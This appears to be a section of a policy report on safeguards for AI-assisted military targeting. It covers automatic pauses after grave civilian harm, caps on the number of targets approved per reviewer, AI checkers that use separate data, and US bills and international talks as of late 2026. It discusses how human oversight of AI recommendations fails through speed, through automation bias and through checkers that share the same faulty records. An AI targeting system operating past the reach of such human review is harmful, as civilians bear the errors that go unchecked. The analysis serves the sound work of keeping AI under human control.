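### An automatic pause after grave harm

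In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), Brian Hudson proposes that if there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm, the military should stop using the relevant AI targeting system in comparable missions. An independent team would review the data and the approvals, and the government would publicly explain the system's role.

Hudson borrows the idea from the "error budget" in software engineering. A company decides how much failure its users should have to tolerate, and if a service exceeds that limit, engineers stop releasing new versions until they fix the problem. The ICRC has similarly recommended that armies retest or suspend AI systems when doubts arise about their reliability, safety or legality.

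After Minab, a sensible pause would have covered fixed sites with old records and let strikes on missile launchers continue. Some Pentagon staff reportedly knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, so the pause could have begun on the first day of the war. Hudson does not specify how many deaths would count as grave or which missions as comparable, and a rule that vague would let commanders decide that the next target was not comparable.

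A rule triggered only by individual disasters would also miss an error spread over many strikes. If planners expect four deaths per strike and ten people die, no single strike may attract much attention, but 100 strikes kill 600 more people than expected. A rule closer to the error budget would pause the system if a sample of 50 strikes killed more than twice as many people as predicted.

Someone outside the chain of command has to judge which evidence is credible, because commanders would have a motive to dispute it and an enemy would have a motive to invent it. The US has lost most of the staff who could do that work.

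### Capping the tempo

The other safeguards all take time, so they will fail if officers have to approve more targets than they can check. A tempo cap ties the number of approvals to the number of reviewers:

daily cap = reviewers × hours each ÷ hours per target

If each target takes an hour to review, 50 reviewers working 10 hours each can check 500 targets a day, so they can approve at most 500. If they reject a tenth, 450 go ahead. A commander who wants 1,000 targets checked a day has to find 50 more reviewers. Cutting the review to half an hour would also let the original 50 check 1,000, so the rule needs a minimum review time that the commander can't change during the campaign.

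Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) quotes a sworn statement from June 2026 in which the Pentagon's AI chief said that a government version of the chatbot Grok had contributed to Maven workflows for striking 2,000 targets in Iran within 96 hours. That averages 500 targets a day, so 500 a day is a realistic scale. A force could keep up that pace and still spend an hour reviewing each target if it had 50 reviewers each working ten hours a day.

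Suppose the software proposes 1,200 targets a day and the army has time to check 500. If it keeps the rest, 2,100 will be waiting after three days, and one added to the back of the queue will wait more than four days for review. Discarding the least important unchecked targets each evening would be better. Giving each target an expiry time does some of this automatically.

A cap can also turn into a quota, so that officers feel they have failed if they approve only 300. And people may find ways around it, as the software company did when it let much of its extra code skip human review. The army would have to block any approval without a completed review, and publish or at least record how often commanders made exceptions.

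### Lost targets, threatened troops and faster enemies

Commanders object that some strikes can't be delayed. A mobile launcher can fire and drive away within minutes, and soldiers under attack can't wait an hour for air support. A cap without exceptions could get soldiers killed, so any workable version would exempt strikes meant to stop attacks that are under way or about to begin. The share of strikes made under the exemption also needs monitoring. If it rises from 5 percent in the first week to 60 percent in the fourth, officers are probably using the exemption for ordinary targets.

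Checks can also take equipment away from troops, because a drone watching an apartment block can't look for an ambush elsewhere. This is hardest to justify when the drone spends a long time watching an unimportant target, and an army can avoid it by not bombing such targets. Fast decisions also endanger an army's own side, as when Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

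The hardest objection to answer is that an enemy with similar software and fewer scruples could strike faster. If one side strikes 1,000 targets a day and the other 500, the slower side may lose its airfields before it can respond. This argument is strong for a war between two advanced militaries, especially for air defence, but weak for Gaza, where Hamas had no air force and Israel chose how many houses to bomb each night.

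It is also weaker for fixed sites such as the one in Minab, because reviewers can check those before the fighting starts.

Retired Lieutenant General Bill Bender, a former chief information officer of the US Air Force, supports oversight by Congress but warns that unnecessary controls could mean missed opportunities. In *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, he told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the hard part would be loosening restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. An army could address this by linking each restriction to a measured result, for example by shortening the minimum review time if the error rate falls.

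In the same article, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, says faster planning may remove a safeguard of conventional planning, in which many people with different expertise check one another as they work. An AI system may consider the same factors as these people, but a planner can hardly tell how it reached its answer.

Protecting civilians doesn't necessarily reduce military success, since bombing the wrong house doesn't weaken the enemy's forces. Crootof cites research on US special operations in which the share of successful missions rose as the rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence may have caused both improvements, so the finding doesn't prove that restraint makes missions more successful.

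Finding enough reviewers may be the biggest practical problem. According to The Decoder, Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career over two decades of counterterrorism, and that he could barely find people for it in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, he admits he shares the military's instinct to say "leave us alone we know how to do this", but argues that safeguards need a basis in law as well as Pentagon policy.

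### More AI as a checker

If people are too slow, software could do some of the checking. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing every target with public services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

A checker should use separate data from the program it checks, because it will miss errors that come from a shared record. Suppose a list of 1,000 military sites includes 10 that are now civilian, and human reviewers would catch half of those without a checker. A checker with separate data flags eight of the 10, along with 42 correct targets, and reviewers resolve all 50 flags correctly. At an hour per site, this review takes five people one 10-hour day. A checker that uses the original database flags none of the 10, because the database still lists them as military.

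| Who checks | Civilian sites that get through |
|---|---|
| People only | 5 |
| AI with separate data, and people check every site | 1 |
| AI with separate data, and people check only flagged sites | 2 |
| AI with the same record, and people check every site | 5 |
| AI with the same record, and people check only flagged sites | 10 |

A good checker is better than people alone, even if nobody looks at the sites it doesn't flag, but a checker that uses the same faulty data is useless at best. It becomes dangerous when staff assume that a site it didn't flag has been cleared, which is a form of automation bias. The software company's experience suggests that they might, since its automated reviews partly replaced human ones.

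Separate data can also be unreliable, because public maps are incomplete in many war zones and an enemy could label an ammunition depot as a clinic. A flag should therefore prompt a human review, not an automatic decision. Planted errors can test both the checker and the people. They would also help apply a standard in a bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin, which would require certain AI systems used in applying force to have error rates no higher than those of trained human operators.

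### Safeguards in force by late 2026

Militaries had adopted versions of some of these measures, mostly before AI targeting became common. None had publicly adopted the full set.

| Measure | Closest known rule or practice |
|---|---|
| Expiry time | US analysts had to warn commanders about imagery more than 90 days old under the 2015 method. A former analyst says fixed targets needed revalidation every three to five years |
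| Fresh look | US doctrine has crews identify the target again before release. Israel's air force was supposed to recheck estimates |
| Separate second source | Israel required two sources before the war and reportedly loosened the rule when it began |
| Upper end of the estimate | None publicly known |
| Planted errors | None publicly known |
| Automatic pause | None publicly known |
| Tempo cap | None publicly known |
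| AI checker | Palantir added a function that flags inconsistent intelligence |

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't clearly define those levels. It covers weapons that can select and attack targets, but not software that only recommends targets to a person. The US defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when it waives the directive (Toh, 2025, *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*). According to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, the act also requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses. Neither provision sets a minimum time for reviewing a target.

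Bills for fiscal year 2027 would go further. The House version would extend the directive to software used for developing targets, choosing weapons and recommending attacks. The Senate committee's version would require systems to let operators supervise and stop them, and to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The committee's version would also create a repository for failures and near misses. The Pentagon's operational testing office would have to check that the systems work in realistic conditions, although the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

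The Senate bill would also require training in how to question and override an AI system's output. A separate Senate bill by Kirsten Gillibrand would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review, and another by Adam Schiff would require tests with a realistic civilian presence. But Just Security found that none of the proposals deals with the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations, and that the Senate bills don't provide for reviews after strikes in which AI contributed to civilian harm. It noted that the US military tends to resist limits on pace. However, Admiral Frank Bradley, the head of US Special Operations Command, said that troops "have to be very careful" about using AI, according to NOTUS's *Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*.

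None of the 2027 provisions had become law by November 17, 2026. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, but a Senate vote to begin debate failed that month, Greenberg Traurig reports. Committee staff were negotiating a compromise, and both bills would expire on January 3, 2027, if Congress didn't finish one.

International talks have focused on autonomous weapons. In November 2026, the 128 countries in a UN weapons convention agreed to "elaborate" rules on these weapons by 2028 but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Banner and Backbone's *No Binding Killer-Robot Rules Before 2028*. These rules, like the treaty that the UN Secretary-General called for in 2023, might not cover a target list that an officer approves.

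US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how much involvement would be enough. A 20-second approval could therefore satisfy the agreement as Bessent described it.
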